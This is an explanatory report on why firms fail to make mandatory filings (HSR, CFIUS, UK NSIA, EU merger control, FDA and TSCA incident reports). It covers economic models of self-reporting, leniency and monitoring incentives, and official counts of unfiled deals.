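# Why firms skip mandatory filings, and what makes self-reporting work

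## Filing duties and the ways firms fail them

A filing duty legally requires a firm to send an authority information about its own conduct. A company that wants to buy a large rival has to tell the competition authorities before the sale goes through. A drug maker that learns of an unexpected death among its patients has to tell the medicines regulator within days. Similar duties exist in foreign investment, chemicals, aviation and banking, and now apply to developers of the most powerful AI models.

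States rely on firms to report this information because firms have it first. Merging companies agree on terms before any official hears of the deal, and a chemical company reads its own toxicity study before anyone else has a copy. An authority could investigate for itself, but it would be paying inspectors to find what the firm already has on file. The weakness of self-reporting is that the information has to come from the party that may gain most by withholding it.

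The Clayton Act of 1914 banned anticompetitive mergers, but US companies had no duty to report mergers until Congress added one in 1976. Before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), companies closed harmful deals before the agencies could review them, and the agencies then faced long lawsuits while consumers were harmed. Splitting up a merged company, which supporters of a notice requirement compared to unscrambling an omelette, was also expensive and often impractical.

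### Before the deal and after the event

That 1976 duty is a pre-approval filing, which means a firm must notify an authority, and usually get its clearance, before acting. It comes with a standstill obligation, which bans the parties from completing the transaction until the authority has cleared it or a waiting period has ended. The U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period* bars anyone from acquiring the shares or assets in question until both sides have filed and the waiting period has expired. Lawyers call a breach gun-jumping, whether the firms close the merger too early or only carry out part of it, for instance by letting the buyer take over the target's pricing decisions.

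A firm must file an incident report after a harmful or dangerous event, usually within a fixed number of hours or days. The deadline tends to run from when the firm learns of the problem, and outsiders rarely know when that was. An authority has a fair chance of discovering an unfiled merger, because a completed deal leaves traces such as a press release, a new name on the company register or a change of directors. It is much less likely to discover an unreported hazard, since a worrying laboratory result may leave no trace outside the firm.

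### What the main regimes require

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Most filings are voluntary, as CFIUS explains in its annual report for 2025, but some are mandatory. Under the rule on *Mandatory declarations* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the parties must file if a foreign government holds a substantial interest in an investor that is taking a substantial interest in a US business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They must also file if the business makes or develops critical technology that it would need US authorisation to export to the investor or to some of the investor's owners. Both requirements have exceptions. The parties must submit either a short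 declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before completing the investment.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act has applied since January 2022. According to the government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, an acquirer needs approval before completion if the target carries out specified activities in the UK in one of 17 sensitive areas, including defence and artificial intelligence, and the acquirer's shares or votes rise above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more. Approval is also required in these areas if the acquirer gains enough votes to pass or block a class of resolutions. A deal that closes without approval is void, though the acquirer can apply for retrospective validation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government plans to raise the number of areas to 19, but the changes still needed secondary legislation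 in late September 2026, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

Whether a merger must be notified under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) depends on size, regardless of the buyer's nationality. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* lists the thresholds for 2026. A deal that leaves the buyer holding $133.9 million or less never needs a filing, and one above $535.5 million needs one unless an exemption applies. Between those amounts, the requirement depends on the size of the two parties. Buyer and seller each file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if either agency asks for more information.

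The EU bases its merger filing thresholds on turnover. Under the main test, firms must notify the European Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. A second test covers some smaller deals that span several member states. If all the parties do most of their EU business in the same member state, the deal generally goes to that country's authority instead. The acquirer files, or the firms file jointly if they are merging or taking joint control. They may sign the contract before the Commission clears the deal, but they may not carry it out until then. The first phase of review normally takes 25 working days.

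The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces duties of both kinds. A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, must submit an application and then wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people. The FDA can halt the plan during that time. During the trial, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Companies with drugs on the market have 15 days to report serious and unexpected adverse events, and makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest phase must also post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

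The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) likewise has one duty of each kind. A company that wants to make or import a chemical not on the official inventory must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand, and since 2016 it has also had to wait for the agency's decision. The incident duty is in section 8(e), which EPA's *Basic Information* quotes. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" EPA when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, unless they know EPA already has the information. EPA counts importers as makers and takes "immediately" to mean within 30 calendar days, but treats emergencies separately.

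### Six ways to fail

Non-filing means failing to make a filing that the law requires, and it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Some firms do not know that they have to file. In one example in the CFIUS rules, a company based in "Country F" buys a US manufacturer whose technology needs no export licence for Country F. But a citizen of Country G owns 25 per cent of the buyer, and exporting the technology to Country G does need a licence, so the parties must file. A lawyer who checked only the buyer's home country would miss this. The British duty can apply even when a subsidiary moves between holding companies in the same corporate group and the ultimate owner stays the same. The FTC accepts that firms sometimes miss HSR filings inadvertently, and it warns that working out whether a filing was due often takes a complicated analysis.

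Other firms know the duty but read it narrowly. Section 8(e) leaves room for this because so much depends on the meaning of "substantial risk". EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015) traces the confusion to the law's passage in 1976 and attributes some failures to report to misunderstandings of "substantial risk" and "actual knowledge". A company might, for example, hold back an animal study with adverse results until its own scientists decide whether the finding applies to people. EPA rejects that reading in its question-and-answer page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*. It says the decision to report should not depend on any judgement about relevance to human risk and, for the gravest effects, such as cancer or birth defects, should not depend on exposure either. But the page also states that only the statute binds companies, not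 EPA's guidance, which leaves room for both honest disagreement and self-serving interpretations.

The harm from late filing differs between the two kinds of duty. A section 8(e) notice that arrives on day 60 still carries the information, but EPA has lost a month in which it could have acted. A merger notification that arrives after closing has missed its purpose, because the authority can no longer examine the two companies while they are separate. The FTC still requires parties who discover that they closed a reportable deal without filing to make a corrective filing, with a signed letter explaining what went wrong.

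A firm can also file on time but leave out required information. Dorsey & Whitney's *HSR Update* notes that parties violate the HSR Act if they close a reportable deal without first filing complete notifications, including the internal business documents the form requires. Incomplete filings make compliance harder to measure because a simple count of forms received includes them as compliant.

When a duty covers only what a firm knows, the firm can shrink the duty by knowing less, for example by cancelling a follow-up study or leaving a contractor's data unread. EPA's answers on section 8(e) partly close this gap. The section does not require a company to search for hazards or make extraordinary efforts to get information from others. But EPA treats as "known" whatever a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know, and neither negligence nor intentional avoidance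 of information removes the duty. A company that never commissioned a study probably has no duty to report under this section, but one that commissioned a study and told the laboratory to keep the results is in a much worse position. The laboratory's silence does not help the company, because independent laboratories have no section 8(e) duty of their own.

The remaining type is deliberate concealment, in which the firm knows the facts, knows that they trigger a filing, and stays silent or sends the authority something false. From outside, concealment can look exactly like ignorance because both leave the same gap in the authority's records, and a firm that is caught has every reason to plead ignorance. Telling them apart usually takes internal evidence of who knew what and when. One of the six types can also turn into another. For example, a narrow reading of the filing duty that began in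 good faith can become concealment once the firm's own counsel has advised against it.

### Lawful avoidance

A firm that arranges a deal so that no filing is due is avoiding the duty to file, which is different from non-filing. The CFIUS rules contain an example. A foreign investment fund buys 10 per cent of a US maker of critical technology and gains the right to appoint a director. The parties would ordinarily have to file. They do not have to if US nationals ultimately control the general partner who runs the fund, and if the foreign limited partners, who only invest money, have neither control over the fund nor access to the company's confidential technical information. If even one foreign limited partner receives that information, that partner's indirect stake does require a filing, and it is non-filing if nobody files.

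Firms have limited freedom to structure deals so that they don't have to file. Under the HSR rules, the agencies disregard any device meant to avoid filing, so two companies cannot split a $200 million purchase in half just to stay under the threshold. CFIUS has similar authority over arrangements designed to evade its review.

### The missing denominator

A compliance rate is the number of filings made on time divided by the number that were due. Authorities know the first number because the filings are on their servers. Suppose an authority received 200 timely filings last year. The compliance rate is 80 per cent if 250 were due and 20 per cent if 1,000 were due, but the authority cannot tell from those 200 filings how many were due.

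The second number is hard to get because most of the facts that create a filing duty are internal to firms. A commercial database may list an acquisition without the export classification of the target's products or the nationality of the buyer's shareholders. A list of all deals would be a poor substitute, since FTC analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service suggests that only around 15 to 20 per cent of US deals are reportable under HSR. The scope of the duty can also be unsettled. In March 2026 the two US merger agencies asked for public comment on whether to change the HSR form and rules to deal with "reverse acquihires", in which one company hires another's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company.

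CFIUS counts "non-notified transactions", but the term covers any deal within its jurisdiction that the parties did not file, and filing was voluntary for most of those deals. The published figure is also for "potential" cases, counted before anyone has established that the committee has jurisdiction. Counts of proven violations are flawed because they rise both when firms commit more violations and when officials search harder. Outside researchers can do little to fill the gap, since US law generally bars the authorities from disclosing merger and CFIUS filings. Even with a complete list of the filings due, researchers could not check which ones were made.

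For incident reports, the missing number is the count of events, and often the only record of an event is the firm's own, if it made one. Clinical trials are a partial exception. ClinicalTrials.gov lists when each registered trial finished collecting data on its main outcome, so anyone can work out when the results were due and whether they appeared, though exemptions and permitted delays require some guesswork.

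## Economic models of when a firm reports itself

Economists usually model rule-breaking as a gamble on not being caught. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Suppose an offence brings a gain of Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to a fine of f. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will offend if Y is greater than p × f. A $1 million fine with a 10 per cent chance of conviction therefore deters that person from any offence worth less than $100,000.

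Since only the product of p and f matters here, a government could halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and see the same number of offences. It would also save money, because police and judges are expensive while a fine only transfers money. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for offenders of this kind is to catch very few and fine them enormously. He also saw limits to this policy, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The early US data he cites on seven felonies usually showed this stronger response to the chance of conviction, but they cover individual criminals rather than companies.

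### The filing condition

A firm that skips a pre-approval filing saves the cost of complying. Waiting for clearance costs the firm an amount D. With probability q, the authority blocks the deal or attaches conditions, which costs the firm L. Filing therefore costs D + qL on average.

Skipping the filing costs nothing unless the authority finds out. The detection probability, p, is the chance that it does so without the firm's help. A firm that the authority catches pays a fine, F, and may have to undo the deal, at an expected cost of U. A firm that cares only about money will skip the filing when

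D + qL > p(F + U)

If delaying a deal would cost a firm $1 million, and the firm sees a 5 per cent chance that review will cost it another $10 million, the expected cost of filing is $1 million plus $0.5 million, or $1.5 million. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, filing is cheaper than skipping only if the fine and the cost of unwinding the deal total more than $15 million. The table gives the same calculation for other detection probabilities, and for a deal in which review would certainly cost the firm $10 million.

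| Detection probability | Fine plus unwinding needed, ordinary deal | Fine plus unwinding needed, deal certain to lose $10 million in review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150 million | $1,100 million |
| 10% | $15 million | $110 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $22 million |

Two-thirds of the saving on the ordinary deal comes from avoiding the delay, so even a firm with nothing to hide has a reason not to file. An authority can weaken that reason without changing the fine by clearing simple deals faster. If this cut the cost of delay to $200,000, the required penalty at 10 per cent detection would fall from $15 million to $7 million.

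A fine large enough for ordinary deals will be much too small for the deals the authority most wants to see. The cost of unwinding partly makes up for this, since an authority is more likely to undo a deal it would have blocked. The British rule voiding unapproved acquisitions works the same way, by raising U.

Deciding whether to report an incident is simpler than deciding whether to report a merger, because there is no deal to delay or undo. The firm compares the consequences of reporting with the penalty for silence multiplied by the probability of detection. That probability is usually lower for an incident than for a merger.

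### What a firm should pay for coming forward

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell worked out what penalty a firm should face if it reports itself. In their basic model, anyone who has done something harmful can report it and pay a fixed sum, r, or keep quiet and face a chance p of an inspection that leads to a penalty, s. Reporting is worthwhile if r is no more than p × s. They conclude that r should be set equal to p × s or slightly below it.

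Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 firms, inspects 10 per cent of them at $10,000 each, and fines violators $1 million. The expected penalty is $100,000, and 200 firms gain more than that by breaking the rule. The authority spends $1 million on 100 inspections. It then offers a reduced fine of $99,000 to any firm that reports itself. All 200 violators accept, because the reduced fine is slightly less than the expected penalty, and breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before. The authority now needs to inspect only 10 per cent of the other 800 firms, which costs $800,000.

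The discount in this example is about 90 per cent. This is less generous than it may look, because without the offer nine violators in ten would have paid nothing. Kaplow and Shavell show that the discount must grow as detection becomes less likely, and they thought the reductions offered in practice were often too small. Self-reporting has a further benefit if firms dislike risk, because a firm that reports pays a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

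The saving from self-reporting depends on how the authority finds violations. If it inspects firms one by one, a report from one firm does not clear the others. If it already knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit, as when a chemical is found in a river, one confession ends the search. The discount for confessing should then shrink as evidence builds up, so that a firm that confesses on the first day does better than one that waits until investigators are close. If the authority relies on officers who watch a whole population at once, like police at a roadside, reports may save nothing.

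Firms could also report a lesser act to hide a worse one. Kaplow and Shavell deal with this by varying the inspection rate according to what a firm reports. Suppose the maximum penalty is $10 million, the charge for reporting the worst act is $1 million and the charge for reporting a lesser act is $400,000. Their formula gives a 10 per cent chance of inspection for firms that report nothing, 6.25 per cent for those that report the lesser act and zero for those that report the worst. A firm that has committed the worst act then expects to lose $1 million whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying.

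The authority must also pay to process reports from every violator, instead of only from those it would have caught. With the inspection figures above, self-reporting saves money only if handling a report and its payment costs less than about $1,100. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that reports of acts whose harm falls below some threshold may not be worth collecting. This is one argument for requiring firms to report only serious incidents, as US chemicals law does with its "substantial risk" test.

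Pollution economists worked on the same problem. Harford's *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (1987) had already modelled a firm that could get away with breaching both its pollution limit and its reporting duty. In 1993, Arun Malik published a model of self-reported pollution, independently of Kaplow and Shavell. According to *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*, Malik's model and Kaplow and Shavell's both imply that self-reporting saves monitoring costs.

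A prompt report may also reduce the harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can make it easier to contain, and the economist Robert Innes built a model around clean-up in 1999. With self-reporting, all violators who report clean up, and they start sooner, whereas without it only those the authority catches have to do so. For incident reports, this may matter more than the reduced need for inspections, since the main purpose of a 15-day deadline for reporting a dangerous drug reaction is to protect other patients.

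Kaplow and Shavell suggest that, even if the theory is right, some firms may stay silent because the discount is too small, because they underestimate the risk or do not realise what they have done, or because they know they are unusually hard to catch. The last possibility limits what a uniform discount can achieve. If the penalty for being caught is $1 million, a firm that puts its chance of detection at 10 per cent would do better to report itself and pay $99,000, but one that puts it at 2 per cent expects to lose only $20,000 by staying silent.

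The same logic applies to corrective filings. In the earlier merger example, the fine and unwinding would cost $15 million. If nobody has asked about the deal for two years, the firm may put the detection probability at 2 per cent. It will then come forward only if it expects the late filing to cost less than $300,000, including any risk that the authority undoes the deal.

### When a larger fine produces fewer reports

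In Becker's model, a larger fine always deters more. Livernois and McKenna challenged this for firms that must report on themselves in *Truth or Consequences?*, a 1996 working paper published in a journal in 1999. They wanted to explain why many firms comply with pollution standards despite low expected penalties. Their model added a reporting requirement and a regulator with the power to enforce the standard. They found that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for non-compliance lead to more compliance. The cheapest way to hold total pollution at a given level was to set that fine at zero.

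The result is easier to understand if we separate the fine for the violation from the penalty for lying about it. Suppose a false report carries a penalty of $1 million on top of the fine, and the detection probability is 10 per cent. If the fine is $200,000, a firm that admits the violation pays $200,000, while a firm that lies expects to pay 10 per cent of $1.2 million, or $120,000, so the firm lies and goes on polluting. If the fine is only $50,000, lying costs $105,000 on average, so the firm admits the violation and pays the $50,000. The regulator can then order it to comply.

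A lower fine tempts more firms to break the standard, but it can still raise compliance if the regulator can quickly get firms that admit a violation to fix it. This is plausible for a factory with a faulty filter, but less so for a harm that has already happened, such as a patient's death, because no order can reverse it. In such cases, a low fine for the underlying conduct weakens deterrence, and the regulator gains only information.

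A larger fine therefore encourages reporting if it punishes silence, but discourages reporting if it punishes the event that the firm has to report, unless the penalty for silence rises much faster. At a 10 per cent detection probability, every extra dollar charged to firms that report must come with an extra ten dollars for those caught staying silent. The conflict is weaker for a pre-approval filing, because the firm has usually done nothing wrong when the filing falls due, and the fine punishes only the failure to file.

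### The incentive not to look

In the models so far, the firm already knows what it has to report. In practice it often has to search for the information, which can be expensive. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) cites an estimate that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at four facilities in Texas. If the firm must report what it finds and the authority then punishes it, the firm may prefer not to search.

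One example is the brewer Coors, which paid for a costly environmental review of its plant in Golden, Colorado. The review found that beer spilled during manufacturing was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

In 1994, Jennifer Arlen set out the general problem that monitoring employees can raise a firm's expected fines even when it reduces violations. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) illustrate it with an example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. If the firm does not monitor, five employees break the law, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation. With a fine of F for each detected violation, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. If the firm monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection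 rises to one in two, partly because the firm's own records can be used as evidence. The firm then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring.

Monitoring has prevented two violations but raised the firm's expected fines by half. That increase grows with the size of the fine, from $500,000 when the fine is $1 million to $5 million when it is $10 million. This effect is the strongest theoretical objection to relying on large fines alone.

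Whether monitoring lowers a firm's expected fines depends on how much it reduces violations and how much it raises the chance of detection. In another example, monitoring cuts violations from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. Expected fines then fall from F to two-thirds of F, which gives the firm some reason to monitor, but too little. If each violation does $1 million of harm and the fine is $3 million, monitoring prevents $3 million of harm but saves the firm only $1 million. A $2 million programme would prevent more harm than it costs, but the firm would not pay for it.

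Pfaff and Sanchirico reach a similar result for a firm that does not know what harm its plant is causing. The firm must pay to investigate before it can fix anything, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of whatever remains unfixed. Investigating therefore raises the firm's risk of fines for problems that are too expensive to repair. The firm also gains too little from repairing the rest, because it would probably have escaped the fine if it had stayed ignorant. Both effects lead firms to investigate less than they should.

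### Ways to keep firms looking

One answer is a legal duty to monitor, with no liability for firms that perform it. In Arlen and Kraakman's first example, suppose a firm that does not monitor expects to pay fines equal to twice the cost of monitoring. A firm that does monitor pays only for the monitoring, so it has no reason to fear what it finds. The rule works if courts can decide how much monitoring is right and can check afterwards whether it took place. Checking is easier for a brokerage that records its calls than for a programme that depends on people's attention. A vague standard can lead firms to monitor too much or too little.

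Another weakness of a duty on its own is that a firm that monitors properly pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour making every firm pay something, and making those that failed to monitor, investigate or report pay much more. Suppose each violation in their first example does $1 million of harm. They would divide the harm by the chance of detection, which gives a fine of $2 million for a firm that did its duty and $5 million for one that did not. The firm expects to pay $3 million in fines if it monitors and $5 million if it does not, so it will monitor if that costs less than $2 million, which equals the value of the harm prevented.

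These fines are not always enough to make a firm report what it finds. Once the firm has discovered a violation, it can report and pay $2 million or stay silent and risk $5 million. Silence is cheaper on average unless the government has more than a 40 per cent chance of discovering the same violation. If that chance is 10 per cent, the penalty for silence has to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a very large gap between the two penalties if it covers facts the government is unlikely to discover.

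Another proposal is to keep a firm's own findings from being used against it. More than 20 US states had passed some form of privilege for environmental audits by the time Pfaff and Sanchirico wrote. For a privilege to work, officials would have to ignore what a firm has told them and build their case from other evidence. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any firm would believe a promise to do that. They also object that a privilege stops the government from using the findings against the employees responsible, and that it requires enormous fines for the few violations that officials discover on their own.

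Leniency, meaning a lower penalty for firms that disclose, can also restore a firm's incentive to investigate itself. Suppose a firm causes $1 million of harm, and a regulator has a 15 per cent chance of discovering it if the firm has not investigated and a 30 per cent chance if it has. Pfaff and Sanchirico's method sets the fine at $1 million if the firm discloses the harm and about $6.7 million if the regulator finds it. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay $1 million. A firm that has investigated would expect to pay $2 million if it kept quiet, so it discloses and pays $1 million. Investigating no longer adds to the firm's expected fines, and it gives the firm a chance to fix the problem and pay nothing.

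This works only if firms disclose truthfully, and Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that they always will. A firm could reveal its milder violations, hoping the regulator will look elsewhere while the serious ones continue. They also think the promised savings in enforcement are overstated. The regulator must stay ready to inspect, or its threat won't be credible, and it still has to audit firms that have not looked for their own violations and so have nothing to disclose.

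Pfaff and Sanchirico's most unusual proposal is to penalize a firm for not knowing about a harm. The regulator would increase the fine whenever it found a harm that the firm would have chosen to fix if it had looked. A firm that investigates would never pay the increase, because it would already have fixed such harms. The regulator does not need to know whether a firm investigated, but it does need a good estimate of the cost of repairs relative to the harm. Criminal law often does the reverse and punishes a firm more severely if it knew about the harm and did nothing. EPA's prudent-person test for what a company "knows" about its chemicals partly serves the same purpose as the proposal, but it rarely reaches a company that never commissioned a study.

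The regulator could also base the fine on how it found the violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico suppose that, among firms that are caught, their own documents expose 70 per cent of those that investigated and 20 per cent of those that did not. A regulator could therefore impose a lower fine when a firm's own documents exposed it. With the detection rates above, a fine of one and a third times the harm in those cases and eight times the harm in all others would make the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of firm. (The article gives the lower figure as one-third, which does not produce that equality.) The scheme is clever but fragile, because a firm that has never investigated would have a reason to leave a few incriminating papers in its files.

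### Where large firms depart from the models

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the maximum penalty is at least as large as the harm. Small firms often cannot pay that much. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study by Mark Cohen that found that 35.7 per cent of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. A large company can usually pay, but the law may cap the fine. In the earlier merger example, if the fine and the unwinding together cost at most $5 million, the firm would skip the filing unless the chance of detection was at least 30 per cent. When the fine is capped, an authority has to rely on finding more of the unfiled deals, undoing more of them or making the review less costly.

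Self-reporting can also damage a large firm's reputation, just as an investigation can. Suppose the penalty for silence is $1 million, the detection probability is 10 per cent and bad publicity would cost the firm $200,000 whether it reported itself or was caught. A silent firm expects to lose 10 per cent of $1.2 million, or $120,000. A firm that reports loses $200,000 even if the authority fines it nothing. Leniency therefore won't make reporting worthwhile for this firm unless the authority keeps the report confidential or the public is much harsher on firms caught hiding something.

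Reputation also does not solve the problem of firms that avoid looking for misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman point out that if the market punishes a company for misconduct whether or not it monitored its staff, the company still has a reason not to uncover the misconduct, just as it does under a fine that makes no allowance for monitoring.

All these calculations treat the firm as a single decision-maker with one set of interests. In a large company, a manager may get a bonus for closing a deal by the end of the quarter and may have left by the time a fine arrives. A compliance officer who would prefer to file may not hear of the deal in time. Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers of public companies bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability. In their view, this makes every form of corporate liability less effective without changing which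 form is best, and it may call for separate penalties or rewards for individuals.

Employees also have reason to doubt a company's promise to report them, because reporting misconduct after it has happened may only add to the company's own liability. A penalty for failing to report makes the promise more believable. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) add in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that the law can deter individuals by expressing social condemnation as well as by threatening sanctions. They argue that both methods require governments to detect misconduct reliably, so an appeal to employees' ethics does not remove the need for enforcement.

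The filing condition also assumes that the firm knows a filing is due. A fine cannot change the decision of a firm that has never considered the question, but it can make a firm that is unsure more willing to pay for a legal check. Suppose a company sees a 2 per cent chance that its deal needs a filing, which would cost $1.5 million, as before. If the fine and unwinding come to $50 million and the detection probability is 10 per cent, skipping a required filing would cost $5 million on average. Learning that the filing is required would therefore save the company $3.5 million on average, and a 2 per cent chance of that saving makes the check worth up to $70,000. If the fine and unwinding come to only $20 million, the check is worth no more than $10,000, and a careful legal analysis may well cost more than that.

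Authorities also make mistakes, which is a reason to avoid very severe penalties for silence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting still saves money when inspections sometimes find a violation where there was none. But if the scheme works as intended, every guilty firm has already reported, so the only firms that pay the heavy penalty for silence are innocent.

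## Official counts of deals that were not filed

Whether a firm benefits from skipping a filing depends on how likely the authority is to discover the deal. An authority can't calculate that probability from its own files, because they don't include the deals it missed. It can count the unfiled deals it learns about, and the US and British governments publish such counts every year.

### From thousands of leads to nine requests

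CFIUS may review a deal that nobody filed if a member agency has reason to believe the deal falls within the committee's jurisdiction and may raise national security concerns. In 2025, CFIUS identified "thousands" of potential non-notified transactions. It investigated 90 of them to decide which deserved an official inquiry. The Treasury then opened 62 inquiries, and the committee asked the parties to file in nine cases. In two other cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before receiving a formal request.

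The year before, the committee investigated 98 deals, opened inquiries into 76 and requested 12 filings, according to Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025). The law firm Wiley's summary, *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, lists five more cases in which parties filed after a first contact. For 2021 to 2023, the National Law Review reports how many deals the committee looked at and how many filings it requested.

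| Year | Deals put forward or inquiries opened | Filings requested | Requests as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 135 | 8 | 6% |
| 2022 | 84 | 11 | 13% |
| 2023 | 60 | 13 | 22% |
| 2024 | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2025 | 62 | 9 | 15% |

The rise from 6 to 22 per cent may partly reflect CFIUS learning to pick its cases, but the first two rows count something slightly different from the others. Hunton (2023) describes the 135 and the 84 as deals that officials had "identified and put forward" for further consideration, while the later figures are for official inquiries. Hunton also warns against drawing inferences from the change between 2021 and 2022, because CFIUS was still clearing a backlog. JD Supra reports that in 2022 CFIUS requested filings for eight more deals that it had identified in earlier years. Adding those eight would lift that year's share from 13 to 23 per cent, so the whole rise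 would have occurred between 2021 and 2022, with no further improvement in 2023.

The dip in 2025 is no easier to interpret. Congress let funding lapse three times, which paused the deadlines on CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total, and member agencies were short of staff. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thinks the lower numbers probably reflect this lack of capacity more than a change of policy. The dip doesn't show that fewer firms were failing to file.

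None of these figures is a violation rate, because most CFIUS filings are voluntary. One deal in the 2024 count was a purchase of land near Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming by a company whose ultimate owners were Chinese and which planned to mine cryptocurrency there. CFIUS learned of it from a member of the public, and President Biden ordered the owners to sell, the most severe outcome a CFIUS case can have. Even so, the buyer had no duty to file, because the mandatory rules cover investments in US businesses, not purchases of land.

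The count can also miss deals that should have been filed, because officials choose which leads to pursue by the risk to national security, not by whether the parties had to file. If a friendly country's pension fund bought into a maker of export-controlled sensors without filing, it would break the law, but its deal might never be picked from the thousands of leads as one of the 90 that officials pursued.

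### Where the leads come from

In its report for 2025, CFIUS says it finds unfiled deals through referrals from other agencies, tips from the public, classified reporting, media reports, self-disclosures, notifications from Congress and commercial databases, but it does not break its cases down by source. Classified reporting, self-disclosures and the use of several databases were first listed in the report for 2023, according to the National Law Review. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* (2025) quotes the committee's plans to hire more staff and evaluate new datasets for this work.

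The US merger agencies use similar sources, except for intelligence. They read the news and the trade press, and they hear from competitors, customers, suppliers, members of the public and sometimes the merging parties. Britain's Investment Security Unit, which runs the screening regime, monitors the market.

Most of these methods are better at finding deals that leave a public trace. CFIUS could learn of a takeover announced in a press release from a newspaper, a database and a rival's complaint. It might discover an unannounced minority stake in a private start-up, with a board seat, only if someone involved talked or an intelligence agency was already watching the investor. The detection probability in the economic models is therefore an average across deals with very different chances of being detected, and the parties usually know whether theirs is easy to detect.

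A firm that does not file also faces a risk that builds over time, because CFIUS has no deadline for reviewing a non-notified transaction. If the committee had a constant 5 per cent chance of noticing a deal each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of noticing it within ten years. It can also undo a deal long after closing. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a Chinese company, Suirui, to give up Jupiter Systems, a US business it had already acquired. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) treats the order as a warning to buyers who close without clearance.

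### What CFIUS publishes about mandatory filings

Parties to a deal state in their CFIUS declaration whether filing was mandatory. In 2025, they reported that it was in 51 of 140 declarations, up from 36 of 116 the year before. The total number of mandatory filings may be higher, since firms can also meet the requirement with a full notice, and CFIUS received 207 of those. The count of 51 covers only firms that filed. It could have risen because more firms complied, because there were more deals, or because the requirement had widened. Pillsbury mentions that broader export controls have expanded what counts as a critical technology.

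CFIUS made two formal findings in 2025 that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. It also continued to receive self-disclosures from firms that thought they might have missed one, and it was still investigating other possible failures. CFIUS received the first of these disclosures in 2023, according to WTTL's *CFIUS Annual Report Released*, and it also issued formal findings of non-compliance that year.

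Dividing the two findings by the 51 declarations gives about 4 per cent, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of firms that fail to file. The findings may concern deals from earlier years, some required filings were submitted as notices, and the calculation leaves out every deal that CFIUS has not discovered or has not finished investigating.

CFIUS disclosed no fines for failing to file in 2024 or 2025. Of the five penalties it imposed in 2024, four were for breaking agreements that firms had made to get their deals cleared, and one was for false statements in a filing. The report for 2025 discloses no fines at all, although Pillsbury cautions that this does not prove there were none.

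Until late 2024, the maximum penalty for failing to make a mandatory filing was $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A Treasury rule issued that November raised the $250,000 figure to $5 million but kept the transaction value as the alternative. For missed filings, the change therefore matters only for deals worth less than $5 million. The maximum for a $100 million investment is still $100 million.

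If a firm assumed that maximum penalty and a 10 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss from not filing would be $10 million. Few firms would run that risk to avoid a month or two of delay. But although CFIUS has made findings of non-compliance, its last two annual reports disclose no fines for it. For many firms, the more credible threat is that the committee will review the completed deal and impose conditions or force a sale.

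### Britain's void deals

The British government received 1,324 notifications under the National Security and Investment Act in the year to March 2026. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) breaks the total down into 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 applications for retrospective validation, which parties make after completing a deal without the approval it needed. The government received 55 such applications the year before.

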